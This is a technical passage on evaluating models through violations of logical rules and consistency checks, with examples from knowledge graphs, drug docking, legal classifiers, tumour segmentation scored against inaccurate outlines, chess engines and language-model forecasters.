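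The ratio is also a poor measure when dᵣ is close to 0 or 1. If a single wrong record gives an otherwise perfect rule a dᵣ of 0.0001, the rule becomes soft, and a model whose predictions contradict it just 1% of the time scores 100. When known facts always contradict a rule, no model can score above 1 on it, because pᵣ cannot exceed 1. This may partly explain why the soft-rule scores on FB15k-237 are all so close to 1.

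Hard-rule scores are raw counts, so a model whose predictions trigger a rule more often has more chances to break it. One Family rule says that if X is Y's brother and Y is Z's sister, then X is Z's brother. In one run, CompGCN broke this rule 1,160 times in 4,626 decided groundings (25%) and UniKER broke it 35 times in 3,158 (1.1%), so UniKER did better by both count and rate. CompGCN did better on the aunt rule, with 6 violations in 662 groundings against UniKER's 27 in 1,013. An evaluator should report the denominators along with the counts, and should report results for each rule as well as the average, because a few rules can dominate the average.

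One mistake can also cause several violations, so the number of violations can differ from the number of mistakes. Suppose a model predicts that Tom is Ann's brother when he is her uncle. If Ann has five siblings and the records list Tom as the uncle of each, this mistake breaks the brother rule five times, and it may break other rules too. A wrong record among the known facts can similarly turn correct predictions into violations. Even when the rules and records are correct, finding the smallest number of errors that would explain a set of violations takes a separate calculation.

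The choice of rules may also favour some models. AnyBURL learns rules from the training data, and Delplanque and colleagues scored it on rules that other programs had mined from the same kind of data. They call its good results "expected given its rule-based nature". UniKER also uses rules. The comparison with CompGCN shows a real difference in how often the models break these particular rules, but rules written by people who had not seen the data would make a fairer test.

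Finally, the score tests each prediction separately against the known facts. If a model predicts that Eve is both Frank's sister and his wife, and neither relationship was in the data, the score misses the contradiction. Delplanque and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to extend the score to sets of predictions.

### Coverage

A low violation count means little if the rules could test only a few predictions. Coverage is the share of predictions that at least one rule can test. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, the rules can test 100 of them, and 5 of those break a rule. The violation rate is 0.5% of all predictions but 5% of the tested ones, and the other 900 are untested. Reporting "5% of tested predictions, with 10% coverage" shows both the violation rate and how many predictions it is based on.

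A model that predicts nothing gets a perfect hard-rule score of 0, just as a model that never marks tumour obeys the bare-glass rule. A model that has to answer can still avoid violations by naming something that appears in no other facts in the data. If it names someone with no recorded relatives as Alice's husband, the answer cannot contradict the family rules, even if it is wrong.

The driving rules show how much the choice of measure matters. Giunchiglia and colleagues calculated that a model that assigned every label to every box would break 214 of the 243 rules, while a model that assigned no labels would break only 2, the ones that require an agent and a location. The second model does well on the number of rules broken, but it breaks those two rules in every box, so it scores 100% on another of their measures, the share of predictions that break at least one rule.

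They then tested six video models and found that more than 90% of predictions broke at least one rule. Most of the violations were probably missing labels rather than contradictions. A model assigns a label when its confidence passes a threshold. Raising the threshold removes labels, which can leave a box without an agent or a location but can't create a forbidden pair such as red and green. The share of predictions with a violation rose with the threshold, from just over 90% at 0.1 to 99% at 0.9, and most predictions broke about two rules, the same number as a box with no labels. The models did also contradict themselves, and all six labelled some traffic lights as both red and green.

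More accurate models did not necessarily break fewer rules. The network RCGRU scored higher than C2D on a standard detection measure (30.8 versus 27.6) but had more violations per prediction.

Individual rules can also have low coverage. Park, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Experimental Electron Density Information to Protein-Ligand Interaction*, ran 22 PoseBusters checks on molecules their model generated. Six of the checks test for clashes with water or with cofactors, which are helper molecules in the protein. Park and colleagues point out that all six passed automatically because the input files contained neither. Two more checks only confirm that the files load, which leaves 14 that a molecule could fail. A reader who saw only "passed all 22 checks" would overestimate how much was tested.

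### Physical checks on predicted drug poses

PoseBusters shows what rules can add to an accuracy measure. Developers usually count a pose as accurate if its atoms lie, on average, within 2 ångströms of their positions in the real crystal structure (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre; the average is a root mean square). Buttenschoen and colleagues ran seven docking programs on a standard set of 85 structures and then asked how many of the accurate poses also passed every physical check. Five of the programs appear here:

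| Program | Type | Accurate | Accurate and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | Deep learning | 72% | 47% |
| Gold | Classical | 67% | 64% |
| TankBind | Deep learning | 59% | 5.9% |
| AutoDock Vina | Classical | 58% | 56% |
| Uni-Mol | Deep learning | 45% | 12% |

DiffDock ranked first on accuracy alone but third when predictions also had to be valid. Nine-tenths of TankBind's accurate predictions failed the validity checks, often because the molecule had the wrong three-dimensional arrangement of atoms. The checks also found different faults in different programs, such as wrong bond lengths in Uni-Mol's predictions.

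*PoseX* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods and found that the latest AI methods beat physics-based programs on accuracy and validity together. Buttenschoen and colleagues' earlier conclusion that no deep learning method yet outperformed the classical ones therefore no longer holds. On 718 recent structures, the AI program SurfDock had a success rate of 78.0%, against 54.9% for Discovery Studio and 47.9% for Glide, two commercial physics-based programs. Letting the atoms settle into a lower-energy position after the prediction removed most clashes, but most of the models that predict the protein and drug together still tended to produce mirror-image errors in the drug.

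As models improved, validity became a poorer guide to accuracy. Scarpellini and colleagues report results for several such models on 196 structures released after 2023. Boltz-1x produced valid poses 93.7% of the time, but only 62.2% were both valid and accurate, so nearly a third of its poses passed every check with the drug in the wrong place. Ranking by validity alone would also put Boltz-1x ahead of AlphaFold 3, whose poses were valid only 66.3% of the time but scored higher on reproducing the contacts between drug and protein (76.1 against 71.3).

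Boltz-1x also steers its predictions towards physical validity while generating them, so its high pass rate partly reflects that steering. *Physically Valid Biomolecular Interaction Modeling with Gauss-Seidel Projection* (2025) presents a method that guarantees 100% validity on its own physical criteria, so those criteria cannot separate the method's good predictions from its bad ones.

Few accurate poses from the best models now fail the validity check. *Pearl* (2025) reports that requiring validity lowered its model's success rate by 0.7% on one benchmark and 0.4% on another.

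The check still finds problems in newly designed molecules, for which no crystal structure exists. *PMO-Dock* (2026) tested 1,335 generated molecules with the best docking scores, and 55.7% passed every PoseBusters check. The docking program may have caused some of the failures, so the researchers also ran 308 real drug-like molecules through it, and 77.3% passed. The generated molecules failed about twice as often (44.3% against 22.7%). Like a soft-rule score, this comparison uses known cases as the baseline.

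### Testing one condition at a time

A rule can reveal mistakes only on inputs where it makes a difference, and ordinary test data may contain few such inputs. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) showed this in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* with small neural networks and artificial legal cases, repeating and extending a 1993 experiment by Trevor Bench-Capon.

The first set of cases concerned a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant had to meet six conditions. One was being at least 60 (for women) or 65 (for men). Another was living less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse was an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the spouse was an out-patient. The researchers trained networks on 2,400 cases, half of them eligible. The networks classified about 99% of new cases of the same kind correctly.

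They then built test sets in which applicants failed at most one condition. When only age and sex decided the outcome, accuracy fell to between 50% and 53%. When only distance decided it, accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. The networks had reached 99% without learning either condition because the ineligible applicants in the ordinary data failed about four conditions on average. Bench-Capon had already calculated that four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of such cases correctly.

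More data helped only a little. With 50,000 training cases, accuracy rose to 99.8% on the ordinary test but was still only 60% to 67% on the single-condition tests. Changing the training data so that each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition helped much more. The simplest network then reached about 86% on both single-condition tests with only 2,400 cases.

Steging and colleagues recommend checking ordinary accuracy first and, if it is high enough, using expert knowledge to design a test set for each condition of interest. Their rules fully determined every answer, so every test case had a gold label. An evaluator who knows only some of the rules can still use the idea by comparing pairs of cases. For example, two applicants might each have a spouse in the hospital as an in-patient and differ only in that one lives 10 miles away and the other 90. A model that grants the benefit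 to both has made a mistake.

The researchers found the same problem with real law. They reduced the Dutch tort law on when someone who causes damage has to pay for it to ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. One condition for liability is that the act must be imputable to the person, for instance because the person was at fault. After training on 500 cases, which covered about 35% of the possible ones, the networks were at least 96% accurate across all 1,024. But Steging and colleagues report that on cases that failed only the imputability condition, their largest networks wrongly imposed liability 87.5% of the time. This figure does not fit the accuracies of 91% to 94% they give for the full imputability test, which imply an error rate between about half and three-quarters on those cases. Even the lower figure is a serious failure, but the overall accuracy could not have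 revealed it, because only 16 of the 1,024 possible cases fail on imputability alone and getting all of them wrong would lower accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points.

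## Scoring image predictions against partly wrong labels

Evaluators can also derive rules from labels that contain mistakes, as long as they know whether the labels mark too much or too little. If a tumour outline is almost certainly too large, the area outside it is probably not tumour, and if it is almost certainly too small, the area inside it probably is tumour. The logical assessment formula, which Yang and colleagues first used on stomach bacteria, uses such rules to compute scores that resemble precision, recall and F1.

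### Turning two bad outlines into a score

The formula needs a model's prediction for an image and at least two inaccurate targets, which are partly wrong but informative labels for the same image. The evaluator states what each target implies about the right answer, compares the prediction with those implications, and builds metrics from the agreements and conflicts.

Yang and Bu applied these steps to breast tumours with two targets. The wide target contains nearly all of the tumour and a lot of healthy tissue. The narrow target contains almost only tumour but misses some of it. The targets give two facts, both soft rules: pixels outside the wide target are most probably not tumour, and pixels inside the narrow target most probably are.

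Comparing a prediction with these facts gives three counts:

- Logical true positives (LTP) are pixels inside the narrow target that the model marks as tumour.
- Logical false positives (LFP) are pixels outside the wide target that the model marks as tumour.
- Logical false negatives (LFN) are pixels inside the narrow target that the model leaves unmarked.

Logical precision, recall and F1 use the ordinary formulas with these counts, so logical precision, for example, is LTP / (LTP + LFP). The same counts give a fourth metric:

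logical IoU = LTP / (LTP + LFP + LFN)

IoU (intersection over union) is a common measure of overlap. Yang and Bu's printed formula for it omits LFN, which would make IoU identical to logical precision, but the values in their tables include LFN. IoU always equals F1 / (2 − F1), so both metrics rank models in the same order, and F1 alone is enough to compare models.

Suppose an image has ten pixels, and pixels 1 to 5 are tumour, although the evaluator doesn't know this. T means tumour:

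| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (unknown) | T | T | T | T | T | – | – | – | – | – |
| Wide target | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | – | – |
| Narrow target | T | T | T | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Model A | T | T | – | T | T | – | – | – | T | – |
| Model B | T | T | – | – | – | T | T | T | T | – |

Both models have two logical true positives (pixels 1 and 2), one logical false negative (pixel 3) and one logical false positive (pixel 9). Their logical precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67, and their logical IoU is 0.5. But model A has a gold F1 of 0.80 and model B has 0.36. The models differ on pixels 4 to 8, which lie between the two outlines and are never scored by the formula.

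Coverage in this example is 50%, because the facts settle only pixels 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10. Pixel 10 doesn't affect F1 either, because correctly unmarked pixels don't count towards it. The unscored pixels are probably also the hardest, because the tumour's real edge lies somewhere between the outlines.

An evaluator can score more pixels by drawing the two outlines closer together, but the facts then become less reliable. If the wide target ended at pixel 4, pixel 5 would count as a logical false positive for model A, even though it is tumour. *LAF-Based Evaluation and UTTL-Based Learning Strategies with MIATTs* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which higher coverage makes an evaluation more complete but can add noise.

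That paper also considers merging the targets into one three-valued target. In the ten-pixel image, a merged target could label pixels 1 to 3 "tumour", pixels 9 and 10 "not tumour" and the rest "undecided" without changing the counts. Merging matters more when the targets contradict each other. If the narrow target includes a pixel that the wide target excludes, a model that marks it gets both a logical true positive and a logical false positive. A merged target would have to give that pixel just one of the three values.

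### What the theorems assume

Yang supports the formula with four theorems. Theorem 1, that the metrics reflect logical rationality, nearly follows from the definition of that term. Theorem 2 extends this to summary scores such as logical F1, which Yang says reflect a method's performance "from the logical point of view", but neither theorem concerns accuracy.

Theorems 3 and 4 do. According to Theorem 3, a small enough logical score reflects the method's true performance reasonably well. According to Theorem 4, a large enough score cannot do so confidently. The proofs of both depend on one equation:

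true performance = logical performance × performance from every other perspective

If both factors lie between 0 and 1, the true performance can't exceed the logical score. A logical score of 0.2 then caps the true performance at 0.2, while a score of 0.9 allows anything from 0 to 0.9. This is why low scores are supposed to be informative and high ones are not.

The equation is an assumption, though. Yang argues that a multiplicative model suits the two kinds of performance because they are correlated, but this doesn't rule out other formulas. If true performance were the average of the two factors, a logical score of 0.2 would allow a true performance anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6.

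The limit does not always hold when F1 measures performance. In the ten-pixel image, model A's gold F1 (0.80) is higher than its logical F1 (0.67). Gold F1 is also higher in four of the 40 results that Yang and Bu report, by up to 1.2 percentage points. Differences between the test images could explain gaps that small, but the formula allows larger ones.

Even if the equation were correct, it wouldn't justify the rule Yang draws from it, that comparing small enough scores can reasonably show which method is truly better. Suppose one method has a logical score of 0.2 and another has 0.3. If the remaining factor is 1.0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, their true performances are 0.20 and 0.15, so the method with the lower logical score is better.

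Yang also gives no threshold for "small enough" or "large enough". The conclusions instead return to Yang's principle that the formula works better on difficult tasks than on easy ones. This also assumes that difficult tasks produce low logical scores. But if a task is difficult because the tumour's edge is hard to find, a model could make most of its mistakes between the outlines, where they don't affect the score.

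The proofs for the tumour facts have a similar weakness. Yang and Bu derive the fact about the wide target from four premises. They assume the first, that the wide target has very high recall, although it is the premise an evaluator would most want to check.

If both facts hold without exception, every logical error is a real error, so a model made at least LFP + LFN mistakes. In the ten-pixel image, LFP + LFN is two for each model, though model A made two mistakes and model B made seven.

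### Training on the same targets: the stomach bacteria

Yang and colleagues used inaccurate targets for training as well as testing. They call the method "one-step abductive multi-target learning". Abduction is reasoning from evidence to a likely explanation. "One-step" means the method revises the labels once, before training, whereas the earlier approach it builds on alternates between reasoning and training.

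The method starts by taking the hand-drawn polygons literally, assuming that every pixel inside belongs to a bacterium and every pixel outside does not. Prior knowledge supports only the claim about the outside, so the researchers limited the claim about the inside to spots that fit what they knew about the bacteria's position, colour and edges.

Finally, they turned the statements into two targets. The wide target is the polygons. To make the narrow target, software picks out dark areas inside the polygons with a grey-level threshold, then finds sharp edges with a standard edge detector. Neither step directly tests whether a spot lies in a luminal area, so the software doesn't fully implement the revised statement.

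During training, the network tries to match both targets. If p is its prediction, t₁ and t₂ are the targets, and ℓ is a function that measures the error, it minimises:

α₁ℓ(p, t₁) + α₂ℓ(p, t₂), where α₁ + α₂ = 1

Yang and colleagues prove that, for two common error functions, this is equivalent to training on the weighted average of the targets. With equal weights, pixels inside the narrow target are labeled 1, pixels outside the polygons 0, and pixels in between 0.5. The network therefore learns to give uncertain predictions for the disputed pixels.

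The researchers had 205 slides, 50 of which they kept for testing. They cut the test slides into 10,432 images of 512 by 512 pixels. The counts below are averages per test image, and the scores are percentages:

| Training target | LTP | LFP | LFN | Logical precision | Logical recall | Logical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide only | 776 | 1,550 | 530 | 33.4 | 59.4 | 42.7 |
| Narrow only | 757 | 348 | 549 | 68.5 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
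| Both | 867 | 393 | 439 | 68.8 | 66.4 | 67.6 |

Nine published methods for learning from noisy labels had logical F1 scores of 40.4 to 43.7 when trained on the wide target, about the same as ordinary training. When trained on the narrow target, they scored 65.3 to 69.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from the narrow target, which contains prior knowledge that the published methods didn't originally use.

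The comparison is partly circular because the same procedure produced the training targets and the test facts. Suppose the threshold and the edge detector often pick out dark debris. A network trained on their output will learn to mark debris, and each debris pixel it marks will count as a logical true positive. A better network that ignores the debris will get logical false negatives.

This objection applies less to the fall in logical false positives, from 1,550 to 348, because that count depends only on the polygons, which every method had learned from. The network could have lowered the count by marking less of everything, but its logical true positives barely fell, from 776 to 757. Logical true positives later rose to 867 when the researchers trained on both targets, but this rise is weaker evidence because it depends entirely on the narrow target.

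Small errors in the polygons could also distort the scores a great deal, because the bacteria cover so little of each image. The narrow target contains about 1,306 of an image's 262,144 pixels. Suppose 250,000 pixels lie outside the polygons and one in a thousand of them is part of a bacterium. A perfect model would mark those 250 pixels, each would count as a logical false positive, and the model's logical precision would be at most 84%. If the rate were one in 200, the limit would be 51%.

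Adding the wide target lowered the scores of two of the nine methods compared with training on the narrow target alone. The researchers then changed the weights for these two methods to 0.4 for the wide target and 0.6 for the narrow one, which gives the disputed pixels a label of 0.4. One method's logical F1 rose from 62.1 to 68.3 and the other's from 69.2 to 70.9. The researchers made this change after seeing the test results, so the new scores may be too high.

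The bacteria had no gold labels, so these experiments can't show whether the networks became more accurate. Testing that requires a task with both gold labels and partly wrong ones.

### A test with gold labels: breast tumours

Yang and Bu ran such a test on two tasks. One was to find tumours in biopsies taken before treatment, and the other was to find what remained of the tumour in tissue that surgeons removed after treatment. Pathologists judged the second task to be harder. Yang and Bu say that accurate labels are difficult to make for both, but they prepared some for the comparison. The table gives the number of test patches, each 256 by 256 pixels:

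| Task | Patches for the wide target | Patches for the narrow target | Patches with gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment (easier) | 248 | 36 | 158 |
| After treatment (harder) | 736 | 358 | 242 |

For each task, they trained a network in ten ways: ordinary training on the inaccurate labels and nine published methods for learning from such labels. They then repeated all ten with an improved version of multi-target training. Evaluation with gold labels had already shown that multi-target training helps, so the question was whether the logical scores would show it too. The table gives the average F1 of each group of ten, in percent:

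| Task | Score | Without multi-target training | With multi-target training | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Logical F1 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 0.372 |
| Easier | Gold F1 | 72.9 | 77.8 | < 0.001 |
| Harder | Logical F1 | 69.5 | 81.4 | < 0.001 |
| Harder | Gold F1 | 58.3 | 69.4 | < 0.001 |

On the harder task, both scores are higher with multi-target training. On the easier task, gold F1 is clearly higher with it, but logical F1 is slightly lower, and that difference is not significant. Yang and Bu conclude that the formula works reasonably well on a difficult task but not confidently on an easy one, as the theory predicts.

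The evidence for this conclusion is thin, because there was only one task of each kind. The prediction about easy tasks is also very hard to refute. Even if the logical scores had agreed with the gold scores on the easier task, that would have been compatible with the claim that they can't do so "confidently", so only the harder task could have counted against the theory.

Besides difficulty, the tasks differed in effect size and in the number of patches for the narrow target. Multi-target training raised gold F1 by 11.1 points on the harder task but only 4.9 on the easier one, so the harder task had a larger effect to detect. It also had ten times as many patches for the narrow target. On the easier task, all logical true positives and false negatives came from just 36 patches.

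### Where the two scores part

Precision and recall show more clearly what happened. Averaging each group of ten in Yang and Bu's tables gives these changes with multi-target training, in percentage points:

| Task | Measure | Change in logical score | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Precision | +7.0 | +15.6 |
| Easier | Recall | −10.2 | −10.4 |
| Harder | Precision | +20.4 | +25.1 |
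| Harder | Recall | +2.9 | −4.2 |

On the easier task, multi-target training made the networks mark less tissue as tumour, so they missed more tumour but made far fewer false marks. The logical scores reflected the whole loss in recall but less than half of the gain in precision, so the two changes roughly cancelled out. The scores probably missed the rest of the gain because many of the removed false marks lay inside the wide target, where the formula doesn't count them.

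On the harder task, precision improved enough to raise both the logical and gold F1 scores. But logical recall rose while gold recall fell. The networks seem to have found more of the obvious tumour inside the narrow target while missing more of the tumour outside it. Logical F1 therefore correctly showed an overall improvement, even though logical recall wrongly showed a gain.

These figures suggest another explanation for the results. Logical F1 may work when a method mainly removes mistakes outside the wide target, and fail when it mainly removes mistakes between the outlines. Difficulty might affect where the mistakes lie, but an easy task with a tight wide target could also give good results.

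The sizes of the scores don't fit the theory well either. Theorem 4 is a reason to distrust high logical scores, but the four highest of the 40, from 82.5 to 83.2, came from the harder task, where the method is supposed to work. The average there with multi-target training, 81.4, is also higher than either average on the easier task, so if 78.9 is too high to trust, 81.4 should be too.

Circularity is a concern here too, because Yang and Bu built the training targets and the test facts by the same kind of reasoning. It doesn't explain the result on the harder task, because the networks with multi-target training also did better there when scored against the gold labels. On the easier task, these networks didn't do better. But the experiment doesn't test how the formula would score a network that had learned a mistake in the narrow target. To test that, an evaluator could train a network on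 a deliberately faulty narrow target, score it against facts with the same fault, and see whether its logical score rises while its gold score falls.

The formula assumes that both targets belong to the same image, but Yang and Bu prepared one set of patches for the wide target and another for the narrow one. Logical precision therefore combines true positives from one set with false positives from the other. Adding patches of healthy tissue to the wide set would probably change the average number of logical false positives, and therefore every network's logical precision, even if no prediction changed. The formula also can't detect missed tumour on a patch with only a wide target, or false marks on a patch with only a narrow target.

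The P values come from comparing groups of ten training methods, so they reflect variation among the methods. They don't show how much the results would change with other patches or patients.

### Ranking individual methods

Evaluators often want to choose the best of several similar methods, which is harder than telling two very different groups apart. A rank correlation measures how well two scores agree on the order. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n methods, where d is the difference between a method's two ranks, the formula is:

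ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For the ten methods without multi-target training on the easier task, the squared differences between the logical and gold ranks add up to 64. The correlation is therefore 1 − 384/990, or 0.61. The same calculation for every group gives:

| Task | Without multi-target training | With multi-target training | All 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 0.61 | 0.58 | −0.03 |
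| Harder | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

With only ten methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the 0.81 does. All four correlations within the groups are positive, so the logical scores probably carry some information about which method is better. But the ranking isn't clearly more reliable on the harder task, because the correlation is higher than on the easier task for one group of ten and lower for the other.

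The correlations across all 20 networks mostly reflect the gap between the two groups. On the harder task, every network with multi-target training beat every network without it on both the gold and logical scores, which accounts for most of the 0.91 correlation. On the easier task, this held only for the gold scores.

A wrong ranking could lead an evaluator to choose a much worse network. On the easier task, the Forward method without multi-target training had the highest logical F1 (82.2), but its gold F1 of 72.7 ranked 17th of the 20. On the harder task, choosing by logical F1 would have selected the network with the highest gold F1 (71.0). An evaluator without gold labels would need some way to tell which of these two situations applied.

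### Deciding whether a task is difficult enough

Yang and Bu use difficulty to make that distinction, and they acknowledge that measuring difficulty is an unsolved problem. They relied on the pathologists' opinion to measure it, and they concede that their results aren't persuasive enough to help decide whether the formula suits another task.

Both groups of networks had lower gold scores on the task that the pathologists called harder, which supports the pathologists' judgment. Average logical F1 would have led to opposite conclusions about difficulty, depending on the networks. From the easier task to the harder one, it fell from 78.9 to 69.5 without multi-target training but rose from 78.0 to 81.4 with it.

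In the 2026 paper on the negative ontology of the true target, Yang proposes estimating difficulty from the inaccurate targets themselves. The estimate is meant to reflect how complex they are to generate and how reliably they approximate the inaccessible true target. Yang says this will help identify tasks that suit the approach. The paper leaves the algorithm's details to a separate online document and doesn't report using the algorithm to predict where logical and gold scores would agree.

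A numerical estimate of difficulty would be easier to apply consistently than expert opinion, but it would still need a threshold. Setting one would take many tasks with both logical and gold scores, and Yang and Bu's experiment provides only two such tasks. Targets can disagree because the task is hard or because the labelling was careless, so estimating difficulty from them could confuse the two. A hard task could also look easy if everyone who drew the targets shared the same misconception, because the targets would then agree closely.

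## Checking forecasts and chess evaluations against one another

Yang and Bu needed two outlines of each tumour to score a prediction. An evaluator who compares predictions with one another needs no labels, only related inputs and a rule for how their correct answers must relate. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues used this approach for chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions. Later researchers automated question writing and developed better scoring methods.

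### Chess positions that must have the same value

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, rates a position from −1 (the player to move will lose) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (the player will win). The rules of chess imply that some pairs of positions have equal value, even if nobody knows what that value is. Fluri and colleagues used four such relations:

- **Board transformations.** Only pawns and castling give a chessboard a direction. Without them, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
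- **Position mirroring.** If White and Black swap their pieces and the turn to move, each side's prospects swap too.
- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the value of the game.
- **Recommended moves.** A position's value should stay about the same after the program plays the move it rates best.

The first three are hard rules, but the last allows small changes because uncertainty falls as a game goes on. Fluri and colleagues estimate the expected change at about 1/N when N half-moves remain, or 0.05 with 20 half-moves left.

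They tested board transformations on 200,000 random positions without pawns, and each of the other rules on 400,000 positions from master-level games. The table gives the share of positions in which two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount:

| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
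| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but could be severe. In one master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. Leela's low rate of contradictions on mirrored positions probably reflects a design choice more than an understanding of chess. It always rates a position from the point of view of the player to move, so a mirrored position gives it almost the same input.

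Random sampling finds rare failures slowly, so Fluri and colleagues also searched for them with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random positions and keeps those whose ratings change most when the board is rotated 180 degrees. It then swaps pieces between these positions, makes small random changes and repeats. The first run found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, nine times the rate for random sampling (0.01%), and a second run found them in 0.2%. But the first run found fewer differences above 0.05 than random sampling did (8.9% against 15.0%). This kind of search can help find a model's worst mistakes, but it can't estimate how often the model makes mistakes in ordinary use.

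Leela's ratings became more consistent when it examined more positions before giving them. With a single position, its ratings before and after a recommended move differed by more than 0.05 in 53.9% of cases. This fell to 19.5% with 400 positions and 6.5% with 3,200. Examining more positions also makes Leela play better, so consistency and strength rise together within this one program.

Consistency and playing strength don't always rise together across programs. Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of another program, Stockfish. The newer version judges positions with a neural network, and the older one uses formulas written by human experts. The researchers adjusted how far each version looked ahead until both played about as well as Leela. Mirroring a position changed its rating by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of cases for the neural version and 1.4% for the older one. An evaluator who judged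 the two versions by consistency would see a large difference in quality, although they win about equally often.

### Forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues next asked two language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, for forecasts about events years away. They wrote 380 questions in 1,220 variants to test whether the forecasts followed four rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Rewording a question must not change the answer. If a quantity can move in only one direction over time, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Everest, its forecasts must move in that direction too. Forecasts must also obey Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A), because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen.

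Each rule had its own violation score between 0 and 1, and a violation counted as strong if it scored above 0.2:

| Model | Opposites | Rewording | Trend over time | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.6% | 30.8% | 42.0% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4 | 10.9% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 58.8% |

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers asked each question several times and took the median. As a control, they also repeated a question word for word instead of rewording it. GPT-3.5-turbo produced strong violations in only 6% of these control tests, compared with about 30% with rewording, so randomness can't explain most of the failures.

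Some of the violations arose because GPT-3.5-turbo overlooked the word "not" and gave the probability of the opposite event. Misreading a question is a fault, but it's different from having contradictory beliefs about the future.

The table's columns aren't comparable, though GPT-4's results suggest that it improved on everything except Bayes' rule. For opposites, the score is the gap between the sum of the two probabilities and 1, so a strong violation is a gap above 0.2. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation, so a gap just above 0.04 counts as a strong violation. GPT-4 may still have been worse at conditional probabilities, but this table can't show by how much.

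The bail experiment used the records of 1,560 real suspects. For each suspect, the researchers created ten fictional ones with a better or worse criminal record and the same demographic details, then asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a fictional one with a worse record. This contradiction is possible only for original suspects who were denied bail, so its rate among them must be higher than 5%, unless the model denied bail to all of them.

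Another legal model, which predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation, was much more sensitive to wording. Rewording only the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions but only 7% of its "violation" predictions.

### Ten rules for probabilities

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this approach into an automated test with ten rules. In the table, F(P) is the probability that a forecaster gives to event P:

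| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q |
| And | F(P and Q) is at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 |
| Or | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and at most F(P) + F(Q) |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) |
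| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) |
| Double conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × F(not Q) |

The researchers took 242 base questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and used another 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. A language model then combined the base questions into related sets and rated how relevant the paired questions were to each other, to avoid odd combinations such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest.

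Another language model call checked that each set had the intended logical structure. This matters because a forecasting question includes detailed criteria for deciding the answer, which can conflict with its title. In one of the paper's examples, the title asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but the criteria accept a landing up to 31 December 2030. If one paraphrase followed the title and another the criteria, a good forecaster should give them different probabilities, and the test would wrongly count this as a violation.

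The researchers then asked the forecaster each question separately. They tested eight language models, some both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 15 forecasters. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets of questions.

### The profit a bettor could guarantee

To compare violations of different rules, Paleka and colleagues scored each violation by the profit a hypothetical bettor could guarantee by exploiting it.

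The forecasts serve as opening prices in a market where a bettor can change any price. If the bettor moves an event's price from p to q, the payoff is ln q − ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The arbitrage score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee.

Suppose exactly one of two parties will win an election and a forecaster gives each a 0.6 chance. The bettor moves both prices to 0.5. The bettor then loses 0.182 on the party that wins, since ln(0.5/0.6) = -0.182, and gains ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on the party that loses, for a profit of about 0.041 whichever party wins.

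If a is the forecast for an event and b is the forecast for its opposite, the general formula is:

arbitrage score = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the score is −2 ln(√0.20 + √0.30), or about 0.01. For 0.6 and 0.6, it is −2 ln(√0.24 + √0.24), or about 0.04. The amount the sum of the forecasts exceeds 1 by doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, but the score quadruples. If b equals 1 − a, the terms inside the logarithm add up to 1 and the score is 0.

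The score is also more sensitive near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its opposite miss a total of 1 by 0.1, as do forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, but the first pair scores about 0.057, more than five times as much as the second. The higher score makes sense because the 0.89 forecast implies an 11% chance of the opposite event and the 0.01 forecast a 1% chance, a difference that would matter a great deal to someone buying insurance.

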